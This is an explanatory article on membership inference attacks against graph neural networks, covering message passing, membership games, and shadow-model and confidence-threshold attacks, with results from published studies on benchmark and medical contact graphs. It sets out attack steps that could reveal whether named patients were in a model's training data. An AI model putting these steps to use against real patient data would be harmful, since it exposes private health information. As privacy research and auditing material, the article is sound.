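# Membership inference and graph reconstruction attacks on graph neural networks using confidence scores

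## Graph neural networks and the scores they return

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from a network of connected things, such as people and their contacts, or papers and their citations. Song, Park and colleagues (2023), in *COVID-19 infection inference with graph neural networks*, trained two of them on contact-tracing records from the South Korean city of Incheon to predict which patients would infect others. The records covered 1,678 people in 183 separate infection networks and included details such as age, gender and symptoms. The people in those networks were confirmed cases, so anyone who could work out that a particular person was in the training data would know that this person had caught COVID-19.

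A membership inference attack uses a model's behaviour to work out who was in its training data. A related attack, graph reconstruction, tries to recover the connections between those people, such as who met whom. Neither requires the model to contain medical data. Olatunji, Nejdl and Khosla (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, imagine a researcher who has a list of COVID-19 patients and trains a graph neural network on their friendships. An attacker who can tell who was in that training graph learns who had COVID-19, even though the model may never have processed any symptoms.

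How much membership reveals depends on how the graph was built. In *AI modeling for outbreak prediction*, Donabauer, Rath and colleagues (2025) used data on 8,372 patients of a German hospital, and more than 125,000 of their movements through it, to build a model that identifies carriers of a drug-resistant gut bacterium. Most of those patients had no usable test result for the bacterium, so learning that someone was in the graph would reveal a hospital stay in 2019, which is itself private, but not an infection.

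### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In the Incheon data, each person is a node and each contact is an edge. A graph can also have several kinds of nodes. The German hospital's graph has nodes for wards, rooms and beds as well as patients. Each node usually has features, a list of numbers that describe it, such as age or symptoms. It may also have a label, which the model should learn to predict. An adjacency matrix records the edges in a square table with one row and one column per node. An entry is 1 if the two nodes share an edge and 0 otherwise, so anyone who recovers the matrix knows every connection in the graph.

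A graph neural network classifies each patient using the features of both the patient and the patient's neighbours, whereas an ordinary neural network would use the patient's features alone. It combines these features by a procedure called message passing. The name comes from *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017), which showed that at least eight earlier models fitted one common scheme and then used that scheme to predict the properties of small molecules.

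The scheme works in layers, and each layer does two things for every node. It aggregates, merging the current vectors of the node's neighbours into a single vector. Then it updates, combining that merged vector with the node's own to give the node a new one. Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, write the step like this:

$$h_v^{(\ell+1)} = \text{UPDATE}\left(h_v^{(\ell)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}\left(\{h_u^{(\ell)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\right)\right)$$

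Here $h_v^{(\ell)}$ is the vector for node $v$ after $\ell$ layers, $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $h_v^{(0)}$ is its features. Neighbours have no natural order, so the aggregation has to give the same result whatever order they are listed in. The update typically multiplies by a matrix of learned weights and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. All nodes share the same weights.

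Four architectures come up again and again in the privacy literature, and they differ mainly in how they aggregate.

- The graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016), takes a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours, in which a link counts for less the more edges its two ends have.
- GraphSAGE, from Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec's *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017), samples a fixed number of neighbours, averages their vectors (in its most common version) and places the average alongside the node's own vector.
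- The graph attention network (GAT), which Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues proposed in *Graph Attention Networks* (2017), also takes a weighted sum, but computes the weight of each neighbour from the features at both ends of the edge, by a rule it learns in training.
- The graph isomorphism network (GIN), from Xu, Hu and colleagues' *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018), adds up the neighbours' vectors without averaging, together with an adjustable multiple of the node's own.

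The choice between adding and averaging affects how much information about the graph the output retains. A node with one infected and one healthy neighbour has the same average over its neighbours as a node with two of each, but a different sum. Xu and colleagues proved that summing, with suitable functions applied before and after it, can distinguish any two such neighbourhoods.

These designs are now used in medicine. The January 2026 review *Multimodal graph neural networks in healthcare* describes applying GraphSAGE and attention to contact graphs of patients and staff to model how infections spread inside hospitals.

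### Why two layers reach two edges out

Suppose four people form a chain in which Ana met Ben, Ben met Chloe, and Chloe met Dev. After one layer, Ben's vector includes Chloe's symptoms, while Ana's includes Ben's but not Chloe's. In the second layer, Ana's node aggregates Ben's new vector, which brings in Chloe's symptoms. Dev is three edges from Ana, so two layers don't bring his symptoms into her vector. In general, a model with $L$ layers draws on everything within $L$ edges of a node.

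In GCNs, however, the weights depend on how many edges each node has. Chloe having a second contact therefore shifts Ana's result slightly, even though no information about Dev himself reaches Ana.

Most of the models researchers attack have two layers. In *Node-Level Membership Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, He, Wen and colleagues (2021) give two reasons: most nodes in real networks are only a few steps apart, and in earlier experiments extra layers did not make classification more accurate.

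A node therefore has no single output, which matters for privacy. Deleting the edge between Ben and Chloe changes the model's answer about Ana, although nothing about Ana has changed. *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (Khosla, 2026) starts its analysis from the fact that, even after training, with every weight fixed, the same person gets different scores depending on which edges are included in the query. The model also answers if it receives Ana's features with no neighbours. So an attacker querying Ana must first decide what to send with her features, and that choice depends on what the attacker knows about her contacts.

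### Logits, confidence scores and embeddings

At the end of the last layer the model has one number per class for each node. These numbers are the logits. They can be negative and they need not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

where $z_j$ is the logit for class $j$. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. These are the confidence scores, and they are what a model usually returns to whoever queries it. Many papers, Olatunji and colleagues' among them, call the whole vector the node's posterior. Softmax throws one thing away: logits of 7, 6 and 5 give exactly the same scores, a gap that matters to anyone trying to run the calculation backwards.

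Training requires a measure of how wrong the scores are. The standard measure is cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. If the first class is correct in the example above, the loss is −ln 0.665, or about 0.41. If the third is correct, it is about 2.41. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the total loss over the labelled training nodes. It does not directly reduce the loss on other nodes, and most membership attacks exploit this difference.

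The vectors inside the model are called embeddings. A node's embedding summarizes its own features and those of its surroundings in perhaps a few dozen numbers. Some authors use the word only for these hidden vectors, while Lassila and colleagues use it for the logits, the final output just before softmax. The two can carry quite different amounts of information, because a hidden vector may have far more entries than there are classes.

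Some models classify whole graphs, for instance molecules as toxic or harmless. They combine all the node embeddings into a single vector, the graph embedding, by adding them, averaging them or taking the largest value in each position. This step is called pooling or readout. A classifier and a softmax then produce one set of scores for the graph. Pooling loses detail, and how much it loses depends on the method. For example, averaging gives the same embedding for one copy of a molecule as for two identical copies treated as one graph, while adding gives an embedding twice as large for the two copies.

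### What the model sees in training, and what the attacker sees

Kipf and Welling trained their GCN on a citation network of 2,708 papers, using the labels of only 20 papers in each of 7 classes. The features and citations of all the other papers were also used in the message passing. This is transductive training, in which the model learns on the same graph whose remaining nodes it will later classify. It makes membership ambiguous, because a paper without a training label added nothing to the loss directly, but its words still contributed to the vectors of papers that had one.

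Inductive training leaves out the test nodes and all their edges, so the model must later classify nodes it has never processed. Hamilton and colleagues designed GraphSAGE for cases such as new posts on Reddit, where retraining for every arrival would be impractical. Inductive training makes membership unambiguous, and He and colleagues, Lassila and colleagues, and Khosla all restrict themselves to this setting. He and colleagues call the attack on a transductive model trivial, since such a model makes predictions only for nodes that were in its training graph. Whether a model is inductive depends more on how it is trained than on its architecture. GCNs began as transductive models, but Hamilton and colleagues derived an inductive version, and Khosla trains GCNs inductively.

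Attackers also differ in their access to the model. With black-box access, the attacker can send inputs and read outputs, as a customer of an online prediction service can, but cannot see the model's parameters. With white-box access, the attacker can also see the parameters or the intermediate calculations. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, point out that white-box access is realistic when a developer publishes a trained model, or when several institutions train one jointly and exchange updates to it. Under their definition, a black-box attacker may still know the architecture, and may receive embeddings instead of scores.

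### Measuring an attack

A membership attack typically gives each node a number representing how likely it is to be a member, meaning a node that was in the training data. The attacker then picks a threshold and labels every node above it a member. Suppose four members get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four non-members get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the attacker correctly identifies three of the four members, a true positive rate of 0.75, and wrongly labels one of the four non-members a member, a false positive rate of 0.25.

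Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, defined membership advantage as the first rate minus the second. The advantage is 0.5 in this case, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. Khosla reports the largest advantage over all possible thresholds, which slightly overstates a real attacker's success, since a real attacker must choose the threshold without knowing the true memberships.

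The area under the curve (AUC) of true positives plotted against false positives does not require choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher number than a randomly chosen non-member. In the example, the member has the higher number in 13 of the 16 such pairs, so the AUC is 0.81. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Neither figure measures how reliable a single accusation is. In the example, a threshold of 0.75 also gives an advantage of 0.5, but the attacker names two members and no outsiders. That is much worse for those two people, and it is why Lassila and colleagues stress performance at low false positive rates. Reliability also depends on the share of members in the population. Experiments often test equal numbers of members and non-members, but Khosla notes that training nodes are typically a small part of the real population. With a true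 positive rate of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.25, an attacker testing 1,000 people, 100 of them members, would flag 75 members and 225 outsiders, so three in four accusations would be wrong.

### The benchmark graphs

Most experiments use the same few public datasets: the citation networks Cora (2,708 nodes, 5,429 edges and 7 classes), Citeseer (3,327 nodes) and Pubmed (19,717 nodes), and the larger Flickr graph (89,250 nodes), from the photo-sharing site. Counts vary slightly between papers. Khosla, for example, reports 5,278 undirected edges for Cora. In Cora, each node is a research paper, its features record which of 1,433 words occur in it, and its label is its subject.

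Cora contains no private data. Researchers use it as a stand-in for graphs they cannot share, which it resembles only up to a point. Graphs differ, for example, in homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to have the same label or similar features. Khosla found that on average 83% of a paper's neighbours share its label in Cora, and 79% in Pubmed. In Chameleon, a graph of Wikipedia articles labelled by how much traffic they get, the figure is 25%.

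## What it means for a node to have been in the training data

In node-level membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular node, such as one patient, was in a model's training graph. In edge membership inference, the attacker instead tries to learn whether two given nodes were connected in that graph. In attribute inference, the attacker uses a person's known features to infer a missing one, though *Does Black-box Attribute Inference Attacks on Graph Neural Networks Constitute Privacy Risk?* (Olatunji, Hizber and colleagues, 2023) found that black-box access to a graph neural network generally reveals little more than standard methods for estimating missing values. In property inference, the attacker seeks a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of women in it. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) rates the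 privacy risk of property inference as low because such a fact is not about any particular person.

Membership needs a more careful definition for graph data than for other data, because a node can influence training through its neighbours as well as through its own label.

### A game between a challenger and an attacker

Researchers usually define membership inference as a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker. In *SoK*, a survey of such games, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) trace the approach to cryptography, where similar games define what makes a system secure. Their main example is the game that Yeom and colleagues wrote for unconnected data. The challenger draws a training set of independent records from a population, then flips a fair coin to decide whether to pick one record from the training set or from the population. The attacker receives this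 record and the trained model, and guesses how the coin fell. In this game, the membership advantage defined earlier equals twice the chance of a correct guess, minus one.

On a graph, the challenger has to begin with a larger graph that contains both members and non-members. Lassila and colleagues and Khosla define games with the same basic steps:

1. The challenger samples some of the nodes, together with edges among them. This is the training graph.
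2. The challenger trains a graph neural network on it.
3. The challenger flips a fair coin to decide whether to pick a random node from the training graph or a random node from outside it.
4. The attacker receives the chosen node, access to the model and some knowledge of the larger graph.
5. The attacker guesses whether the node was in the training graph.

The two games differ mainly in step 4. Lassila and colleagues give the attacker the entire larger graph, with every feature, label and edge, but not the list of nodes that the challenger sampled. The attacker can query the model any number of times with any valid graph, and may also know its architecture and training algorithm. Lassila and colleagues accept that this makes the attacker unusually strong. They want to audit models, and for that purpose overestimating an attacker is safer than underestimating one.

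Khosla lets the attacker's knowledge vary. The attacker has their own graph, $\mathcal{G}_{Adv}$, which may be the full graph, a list of nodes with features but no edges, or something in between. Khosla expects real attackers to have partial or noisy knowledge. For example, a healthcare provider might train a model on part of a population's social network. Much of that network could be public even though the list of people in the study is private.

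In both games, the attacker has the advantage of knowing the target's true label. The label is needed to calculate the loss, but in a medical model it could be the diagnosis itself. In Khosla's experiments, the attacker also knows the true membership of between 10% and 80% of the nodes, which the game does not provide. This deliberate simplification is meant to separate the effect of edges from the effect of the attacker's training data.

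### Guessing without the model

In the game of Yeom and colleagues, a record drawn from the population may also be in the training set. The two graph games prevent this by drawing non-members only from outside the training graph. Salem and colleagues repeat a warning from Yeom and colleagues that this kind of exclusion can let an attacker gain an advantage without looking at the model. Suppose half of all draws from a population produce the same record. A training set of any reasonable size will almost certainly contain that record, so an attacker who calls it a member and everything else a non-member gets an advantage of nearly 0.5.

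Training nodes may be collected by snowball sampling, in which the researcher starts with a few people, adds some of their contacts, then some of the contacts' contacts, and so on. Contact tracing works in much the same way. Khosla points out that snowball sampling reaches well-connected people more often, so an attacker who knows the method can guess that they are more likely to be members. Part of the attack's measured advantage would then come from the sampling, and the fair comparison is with an attacker who has the same graph but no model.

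Yıldırım and Khosla (2026), in *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks*, therefore give each node its own prior probability of membership. If $w$ is what the attacker observes from the trained model, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{member} \mid w)}{\Pr(\text{non-member} \mid w)} = \frac{\Pr(\text{member})}{\Pr(\text{non-member})} \times \frac{f(w \mid \text{member})}{f(w \mid \text{non-member})}$$

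where $f$ measures how likely the observation is in each case. Suppose the observation is nine times as likely if the person is a member. For someone with many contacts and a prior of 50%, the probability of membership rises to 90%. For someone with few contacts and a prior of 10%, it rises only to 50%. The model has provided equally strong evidence about both people, but the attacker can be confident about only one of them.

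Their definition of privacy limits the ratio on the left, and it allows separate limits for confidently concluding that a node was in the training data and that it was not. Usually only membership is sensitive. But if a company trains a model on employees it has shortlisted for leadership, anyone who can show that a colleague was not in the data learns that the company did not shortlist that colleague.

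### The same node with different neighbours

For ordinary data, the attacker submits a record and the model either trained on that record or did not. On a graph, the query can also include neighbours, and Khosla writes the input for node $v$ as

$$z_v = \left(x_v,\ y_v,\ \mathcal{N}^L(v),\ \{x_u : u \in \mathcal{N}^L(v)\}\right)$$

which consists of the node's features, its label, the set of nodes within $L$ edges of it, and the features of those nodes. (The label is there for the attacker's use, since the model doesn't need it to compute scores.) The attacker builds this from $\mathcal{G}_{Adv}$, so two attackers with different graphs will submit different inputs for the same node.

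In the earlier chain, Ana met Ben, Ben met Chloe and Chloe met Dev. Suppose the challenger samples Ana, Ben and Dev, but not Chloe. A two-layer model then received Ana with only Ben during training. An attacker who has the full graph would submit Ana with both Ben and Chloe, while an attacker with no edges would submit Ana alone. Neither input matches the one from training, but Ana is still a member because the game asks whether the challenger sampled the node, not whether the submitted neighbourhood appeared in training.

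The first attacker cannot choose the right input either. To reproduce Ana's training neighbourhood, they would have to know that Chloe was not a member, and they do not know which other people were members.

How serious this mismatch is depends on how members and non-members are connected. Olatunji and colleagues defined two settings in 2021 that later work still uses:

- **Train on subgraph, test on full graph.** The attacker has the whole graph, including any edges between members and non-members, but does not know which part the model trained on. Ana's case belongs here, and so does the game of Lassila and colleagues.
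- **Train on subgraph, test on subgraph.** No edges connect members to non-members. The attacker has both parts of the graph and does not know which was for training. An example would be the social networks of two towns whose residents have never met, where the model trained on one town.

In the second setting, the attacker knows exactly the neighbourhood each member had in training. Niu, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Graph Transductive Defense* that this effectively turns the problem into ordinary membership inference without a graph. That is a slight exaggeration, since the scores still depend on neighbours, but this setting does remove the mismatch.

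Having no edges between members and non-members also helps an attacker. Every node in a connected group then has the same status, so an attacker who is sure about one node knows the status of the whole group. The attack that Olatunji and colleagues tested classifies nodes one at a time and does not use this information. Results from the second setting could therefore understate what an attacker might achieve there, and the setting is also unrealistic for most social networks.

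### Hard cases

An attacker may query a member with edges that were absent from training. The node is still a member under both games, but the input may be unlike the one the model was trained on. When Khosla randomly sampled 10% of the nodes in Cora, the training graphs had an average of 0.32 edges per node, compared with 3.90 in the full graph. At least two thirds of the members must therefore have had no neighbours in training. For these nodes, a query matches the training input only if it leaves out their real neighbours and uses their features alone.

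Snowball sampling keeps more edges, an average of 1.68 per node in the same experiment. But it includes only the edges that the sampling followed, so the training graph may lack an edge between two members who know each other. An attack that fails with one version of a node's neighbourhood may still succeed with another.

Chloe is a non-member whose neighbours, Ben and Dev, are both members. The challenger left her out of the training data, so her features played no part in training. An attacker may easily misclassify her, because a query about her includes the features of people the model was trained on. He and colleagues note that a query that includes everything within two edges will often mix members and non-members.

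Chloe's neighbours can also help show that she was not in the training data. Lassila and colleagues proved that the best possible attack takes into account how the target's presence changes the losses of nearby members. Because the model learned to classify Ben without Chloe's features, connecting her to him may well make its prediction for Ben worse, which would be evidence that she was not a member. Only neighbours who are members contribute to this part of the calculation, so someone surrounded by members may benefit from it, but the attacker has to estimate who those members are.

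Definitions disagree on whether an unlabelled node that took part in message passing is a member. Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar (2020), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding*, define a member as a node in the training graph, which would include an unlabelled one. Yıldırım and Khosla also define membership by selection into the training graph, and explicitly not by whether a node had a label. Lassila and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that messages pass only between labelled nodes. Niu and colleagues, who study models that train on the whole graph, count as members only nodes whose labels contributed to the loss.

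The choice of definition matters for the German hospital graph because many of its patients had no usable test result. If a model uses these patients in message passing, they are members under the first definition, and discovering their membership reveals a hospital stay. Under the definition of Niu and colleagues they are non-members, and identifying the members reveals which patients had a usable result. Both facts are private, and an attack designed to find one may miss the other. For example, an attack that looks for unusually low loss has less evidence to use when the patient had no label in training.

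### When the whole graph was in training

The last case is normal in transductive training, a setting that nearly all work on node membership excludes, for different reasons. According to He and colleagues, the attack is trivial there because every node the model can classify is a member. Yıldırım and Khosla consider membership ill-defined in this setting. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Node-Level Graph Neural Networks* (2022) excludes it because training partly uses the test nodes. Lassila and colleagues see no significant privacy concern, since the data holder typically keeps the model and uses it to fill in missing labels.

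The argument of He and colleagues is correct if membership means presence in the graph, but it should not reassure the people in the data, because an attack can be trivial when the attacker always succeeds. If a hospital offered a public service that returned scores for named patients from a transductive model, any answer would confirm that the person was in its graph. Lassila and colleagues' reassurance depends on the hospital keeping the model private.

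The argument also does not establish which nodes had labels in training. Niu and colleagues call this label membership, and they tested how well an attacker could infer it. They trained models on whole graphs with labels for half of the nodes. Their attacker learned from a shadow model, a stand-in for the target that the attacker trains. The shadow model used the same graph and the same labelled nodes as the target. No real attacker would know the labelled nodes, since those are what the attack is meant to infer. Niu and colleagues chose this setup as a worst case for testing defences.

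Even when the attacker knew which nodes were labelled in the target's training data, the attack did only modestly better than guessing. Its AUC against an undefended GCN was 0.57 on Cora, 0.60 on Citeseer and 0.52 on Pubmed, and its AUC against a GCN variant on Chameleon was 0.55. A second attacker's shadow model used labelled nodes that overlapped as little as possible with the target's. On synthetic graphs, the first attacker's advantage over the second was smallest when the edges carried no information about the labels, and it grew as the edges became more informative.

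So label membership is a meaningful question, and these models leak some information about it. The low scores may be partly due to the attack, which trains a single classifier to recognise members from a shadow model's outputs. On inductive models, Lassila and colleagues found that such classifiers did much worse than attacks that compare each node's loss with the loss expected for that node. A stronger attack might find more leakage in the transductive setting too.

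## Training an attack on a shadow model's confidence scores

Training pushes a model to give high probabilities to the correct classes of its training nodes, so members often get higher top scores than non-members. But an attacker who sees a top score of 0.8 still has to decide whether that is high enough to suggest membership. To learn the boundary, they need score vectors known to come from members and others known to come from non-members. They can't get these from the target model because its owner keeps the list of members secret.

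The attacker usually trains a shadow model on data they already have. They choose its training nodes, so they know which are members. If the shadow and target models behave alike, a rule that separates members from non-members using the shadow model's scores should also work on the target's.

### The attack step by step

The attacker starts with a shadow dataset, a graph with features, labels and edges that ideally resembles the target's training data. The version that He and colleagues use comes down to six steps:

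1. Split the nodes of the shadow dataset at random into two halves.
2. Train a graph neural network on the first half, using only the edges inside it. This is the shadow model.
3. Query the shadow model about every node in both halves and record the scores.
4. Label each score vector from the first half "member" and each one from the second half "non-member".
5. Train a small classifier, the attack model, to predict these labels from the scores.
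6. Query the target model about the node of interest and give its scores to the attack model, which estimates how likely the node is to be a member.

The attack model never receives the node's features or edges, which affect its prediction only through the confidence scores. In steps 3 and 6, the attacker has to choose whether to send a node alone or with its neighbours.

To test the attack, He and colleagues split each benchmark graph at random into a target half and a shadow half, then split each half again. For Cora, this leaves 677 papers to train the target model and 677 to serve as non-members, so random guessing would be right half the time. A random quarter of the nodes contains both ends of only about one edge in sixteen, so the target model trains on roughly 340 citations. The shadow model trains on a similar number, and the two models' training graphs share no nodes or edges.

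### An example with invented scores

Suppose the models have four classes, and the attack model looks only at the highest score, $p_{(1)}$, and the second highest, $p_{(2)}$. Among the shadow model's outputs, a typical member has scores of 0.02, 0.95, 0.02 and 0.01, while a typical non-member has 0.40, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.05. After training on hundreds of such vectors, a very simple attack model might arrive at this rule:

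$$\Pr(\text{member}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}, \qquad s = 8p_{(1)} - 4p_{(2)} - 4$$

The attacker now queries the target model about two people. The first person's confidence scores are 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.93, so $s$ is 3.32 and the estimated probability of membership is 0.97. The second person's scores are 0.48, 0.12, 0.35 and 0.05, so $s$ is −1.56 and the estimated probability is 0.17. If the first person is a member and the second is not, the attack has classified both correctly.

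The rule fails on a non-member who is easy to classify. Someone whose features are typical of their class might get 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01 from a model that never trained on them. The rule gives this person a 0.97 probability of membership as well, because the attacker can't tell from the scores that almost any model would have been equally confident. Real attack models are small neural networks and can learn more complicated boundaries, but they can't separate two people whose inputs are the same.

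### From a hundred shadow models to one

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They attacked models trained on images, shopping records and hospital stays, not graphs. For each dataset, they trained between 10 and 100 shadow models. They also trained a separate attack model for each class, because a model's scores depend heavily on the record's true class. Their attacker therefore has to know that class.

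"Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models" tested the attack on models that Google's and Amazon's online services had trained on 10,000 shopping records. The attacker did not know what kind of model either service used, but could train the shadow models through the same service. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's. Against a Google model trained on hospital records from Texas, it was over 70%.

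Their attacker could also work without real data. The attacker started with a random record, changed a few features at a time, and kept the changes that made the target model more confident in a chosen class. An attack using shadow models trained on these invented records was still 90% accurate against Google's models. On a graph, an attacker would also have to invent plausible edges. The early attacks on graph neural networks avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker has a real graph.

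Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed in *ML-Leaks* that a much simpler attack works about as well. They used one shadow model and one attack model, and gave the attack model only the three highest scores, in descending order. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, both precision (the share of flagged records that really are members) and recall (the true positive rate) were 0.95. The original method, with 10 shadow models and 100 attack models, had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.94.

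Shokri and colleagues expected more shadow models to make the attack more accurate, but Salem and colleagues found no significant difference when they varied the number from 1 to 10 on four datasets. CIFAR-100 was an easy case, though, because the target model was 78 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones. When members stand out that clearly, one shadow model may be enough to distinguish them from non-members.

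Salem and colleagues also tried an attack without a shadow model, which calls a record a member if its highest confidence score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the attacker sends the target 1,000 random inputs, which are almost certainly not training records, and picks a value that 10% of their highest scores exceed. This attack did only slightly worse than those with a shadow model, although it failed on some datasets. Yeom and colleagues had already found that a simple threshold came "surprisingly close" to the accuracy of Shokri and colleagues' attack, and *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses thresholds for most of its experiments for the same reason.

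These results suggest that a shadow model is mainly useful for choosing the cut-off. That still helps the attacker, because Salem and colleagues found no fixed value, such as 0.5, that worked well on every dataset.

### The first attacks on graph neural networks

Duddu and colleagues brought both approaches to graphs in 2020, attacking GraphSAGE models trained on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. In their shadow attack, the attacker knows the target's architecture and has a separate graph from the same source, which is enough to train one shadow model. In their confidence attack, the attacker has neither and compares each node's highest confidence score with a threshold.

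The confidence attack was more accurate than the shadow attack, even though its attacker knew less. It was right for 78% of nodes on Cora, 64% on Citeseer and 61% on Pubmed, compared with 62%, 61% and 56% for the shadow attack. (The paper prints the corresponding advantages for Cora and Citeseer the wrong way round.) Duddu and colleagues' explanation is that the confidence attack applies a threshold directly to the target's scores, whereas the shadow attack learns from a substitute model and is less accurate if the substitute is a poor match.

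That is plausible, but the comparison may overstate how well the threshold attack works. Their attacker tries a range of values and keeps the one that best suits the purpose. Choosing the most accurate value would require knowing who the members are, and the paper gives no procedure for choosing it without that knowledge, such as the random inputs used by Salem et al. The shadow attack, by contrast, has to fix its boundary before it is used on the target. He et al. later complained that this early work "lacks a clear attack methodology".

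In 2021 Olatunji and colleagues tested the shadow attack on four architectures: GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and SGC, a simplified GCN without the non-linear step between layers. Their attack model receives the whole score vector. They argue that a longer vector gives the attack more information, which would partly explain why it did worse on Pubmed, with three classes, than on Cora, with seven, or Citeseer, with six. They also partly attribute the low result to Pubmed having the fewest features of the three graphs, so the effect of the extra scores is hard to isolate. Salem and colleagues had found that using more than three scores made little difference on most of the non-graph datasets they tried.

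An attacker can train the shadow model in two ways. In the first, the attacker queries the target model on each node in the shadow training set and trains the shadow model to reproduce its scores. This takes 630 queries for Cora and 4,500 for Pubmed, which the target's owner might notice. In the second, the attacker trains the shadow model on the nodes' true labels, which requires no queries to the target. The attack worked about equally well either way, with differences of around 0.02. An attacker with a suitable labelled graph can therefore prepare the whole attack before querying the target, and then needs to query it only about the people of interest.

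He and colleagues published their version the same year, targeting GraphSAGE, GAT and GIN. Their attack model receives only the two highest confidence scores. They criticised Olatunji and colleagues for always querying a node together with its neighbours, and also tested queries that used only the node's features.

### Why the scores are sorted

Cutting the attack model's input to two scores lets the attacker use a shadow dataset with a different number of classes from the target's. A shadow model trained on Citeseer returns six scores, while a target trained on Cora returns seven, and an attack model built for six inputs can't accept seven. Even if the numbers matched, the third score would refer to one research subject in Citeseer and an unrelated one in Cora, so what the attack model learned about that position wouldn't apply to the target.

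Sorting the scores removes the information about which class each one belongs to, and keeping only the top two or three gives every vector the same length. The remaining scores show how far the highest exceeds the next one or two. In the invented example, the attacker could apply the same rule to a target with 4 classes or 40.

However, the attack model then cannot determine whether the prediction was right. A member whose correct class gets 0.9 looks the same as a non-member whose wrong class gets 0.9, although an attack that uses the true label can distinguish them.

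Datasets still differ after their confidence scores are sorted. A model that scores every class equally gives a top score of 0.17 with 6 classes and 0.014 with 70. Salem and colleagues plotted the top three scores of members and non-members from several datasets. For CIFAR-100 and a collection of newsgroup posts, members and non-members formed tight clusters on either side of a boundary that the two datasets shared. An attack built with a shadow model trained on the posts reached a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.93 against the CIFAR-100 classifier. Handwritten digits and one set of shopping records showed no clear clusters, and the attack did not transfer.

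### Using a shadow graph from somewhere else

The ability to switch datasets matters because an attacker targeting a hospital's model is unlikely to have another hospital's contact records. He et al. expected switching to be easier with graphs than with other data because real graphs from different sources share many properties, such as having a few nodes with very many edges, and because graph neural networks come in fewer and shallower designs than image classifiers.

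They tested every combination of four datasets. Two were Cora and Citeseer. The others were Cora-full, an extended version of Cora with 19,793 papers in 70 classes, and LastFM, a social network of 7,624 music listeners in 18 classes. Both the target and the shadow model were GraphSAGE, and the attack model received the top two scores from a query with neighbours and the top two from a query without them. The table gives the attack's accuracy when the shadow data came from the same dataset as the target's, and then the change in percentage points when it came from another one:

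| Target trained on | Accuracy with matching shadow data | Change with Cora | Change with Citeseer | Change with Cora-full | Change with LastFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.767 | – | +0.8 | −5.2 | −2.4 |
| Citeseer | 0.801 | −1.0 | – | −3.7 | −2.8 |
| Cora-full | 0.767 | −4.6 | −3.1 | – | −6.2 |
| LastFM | 0.687 | +0.9 | +0.6 | −4.4 | – |

An attacker targeting the Cora model did slightly better with Citeseer as the shadow dataset (0.775) than with other papers from Cora (0.767). He et al. conclude that the attacker does not need data from the same source. The table largely supports this conclusion, but Citeseer's success on Cora is not typical. Of the 12 combinations with a shadow dataset from a different source, 3 did better than the same-source attack and 9 did worse. The average drop was 2.6 percentage points, and the largest was 6.2, when LastFM replaced Cora-full as the shadow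 dataset.

Whether the shadow and target graphs cover similar subjects seems to matter little. Cora-full was the worst shadow dataset for each of the other three targets, including Cora, which it extends. One possible reason is that its 70 classes may shift the typical top scores of both members and non-members, but He and colleagues did not test this.

Olatunji and colleagues tried one such switch, attacking models trained on Cora with a shadow model trained on Citeseer. Instead of the whole score vector, they used a fixed number of the highest scores, in order. Precision held up, and rose for GCN and GAT. Recall fell by 13% for GCN and by 16% for GAT and SGC, and stayed the same for GraphSAGE. For GAT, the attack had a precision of 0.723 and a recall of 0.552, so it found just over half of the members, and more than a quarter of the nodes it labelled as members were not members.

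A cut-off that is too high for Cora would produce this pattern. The attack model would learn such a cut-off if the Citeseer model is more confident about its members than the Cora model is about its own. It would then miss members with lower top scores, but the nodes it flagged would be at least as likely to be members as before. The results of He and colleagues are compatible with this explanation, because they switched datasets only with GraphSAGE, the one architecture whose recall did not fall.

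Olatunji and colleagues call the loss from using a mismatched shadow model minimal, which is true for an attacker who wants to expose a few people with some confidence. But a company that used such a model to check its own system would underestimate how many people were at risk.

### Using a different architecture

An attacker may also not know how the target model aggregates features from neighbouring nodes. For GraphSAGE targets, He and colleagues replaced the GraphSAGE shadow model with GIN, and attack accuracy fell only from 0.767 to 0.753 on Cora-full and by less than one percentage point on the other three datasets. GAT was a poorer substitute, with an accuracy of 0.717 on Cora-full and 0.742 on Cora, though it made no real difference on LastFM. Against a GAT target with 32 hidden units, GraphSAGE shadow models with 16 to 128 hidden units did about equally well.

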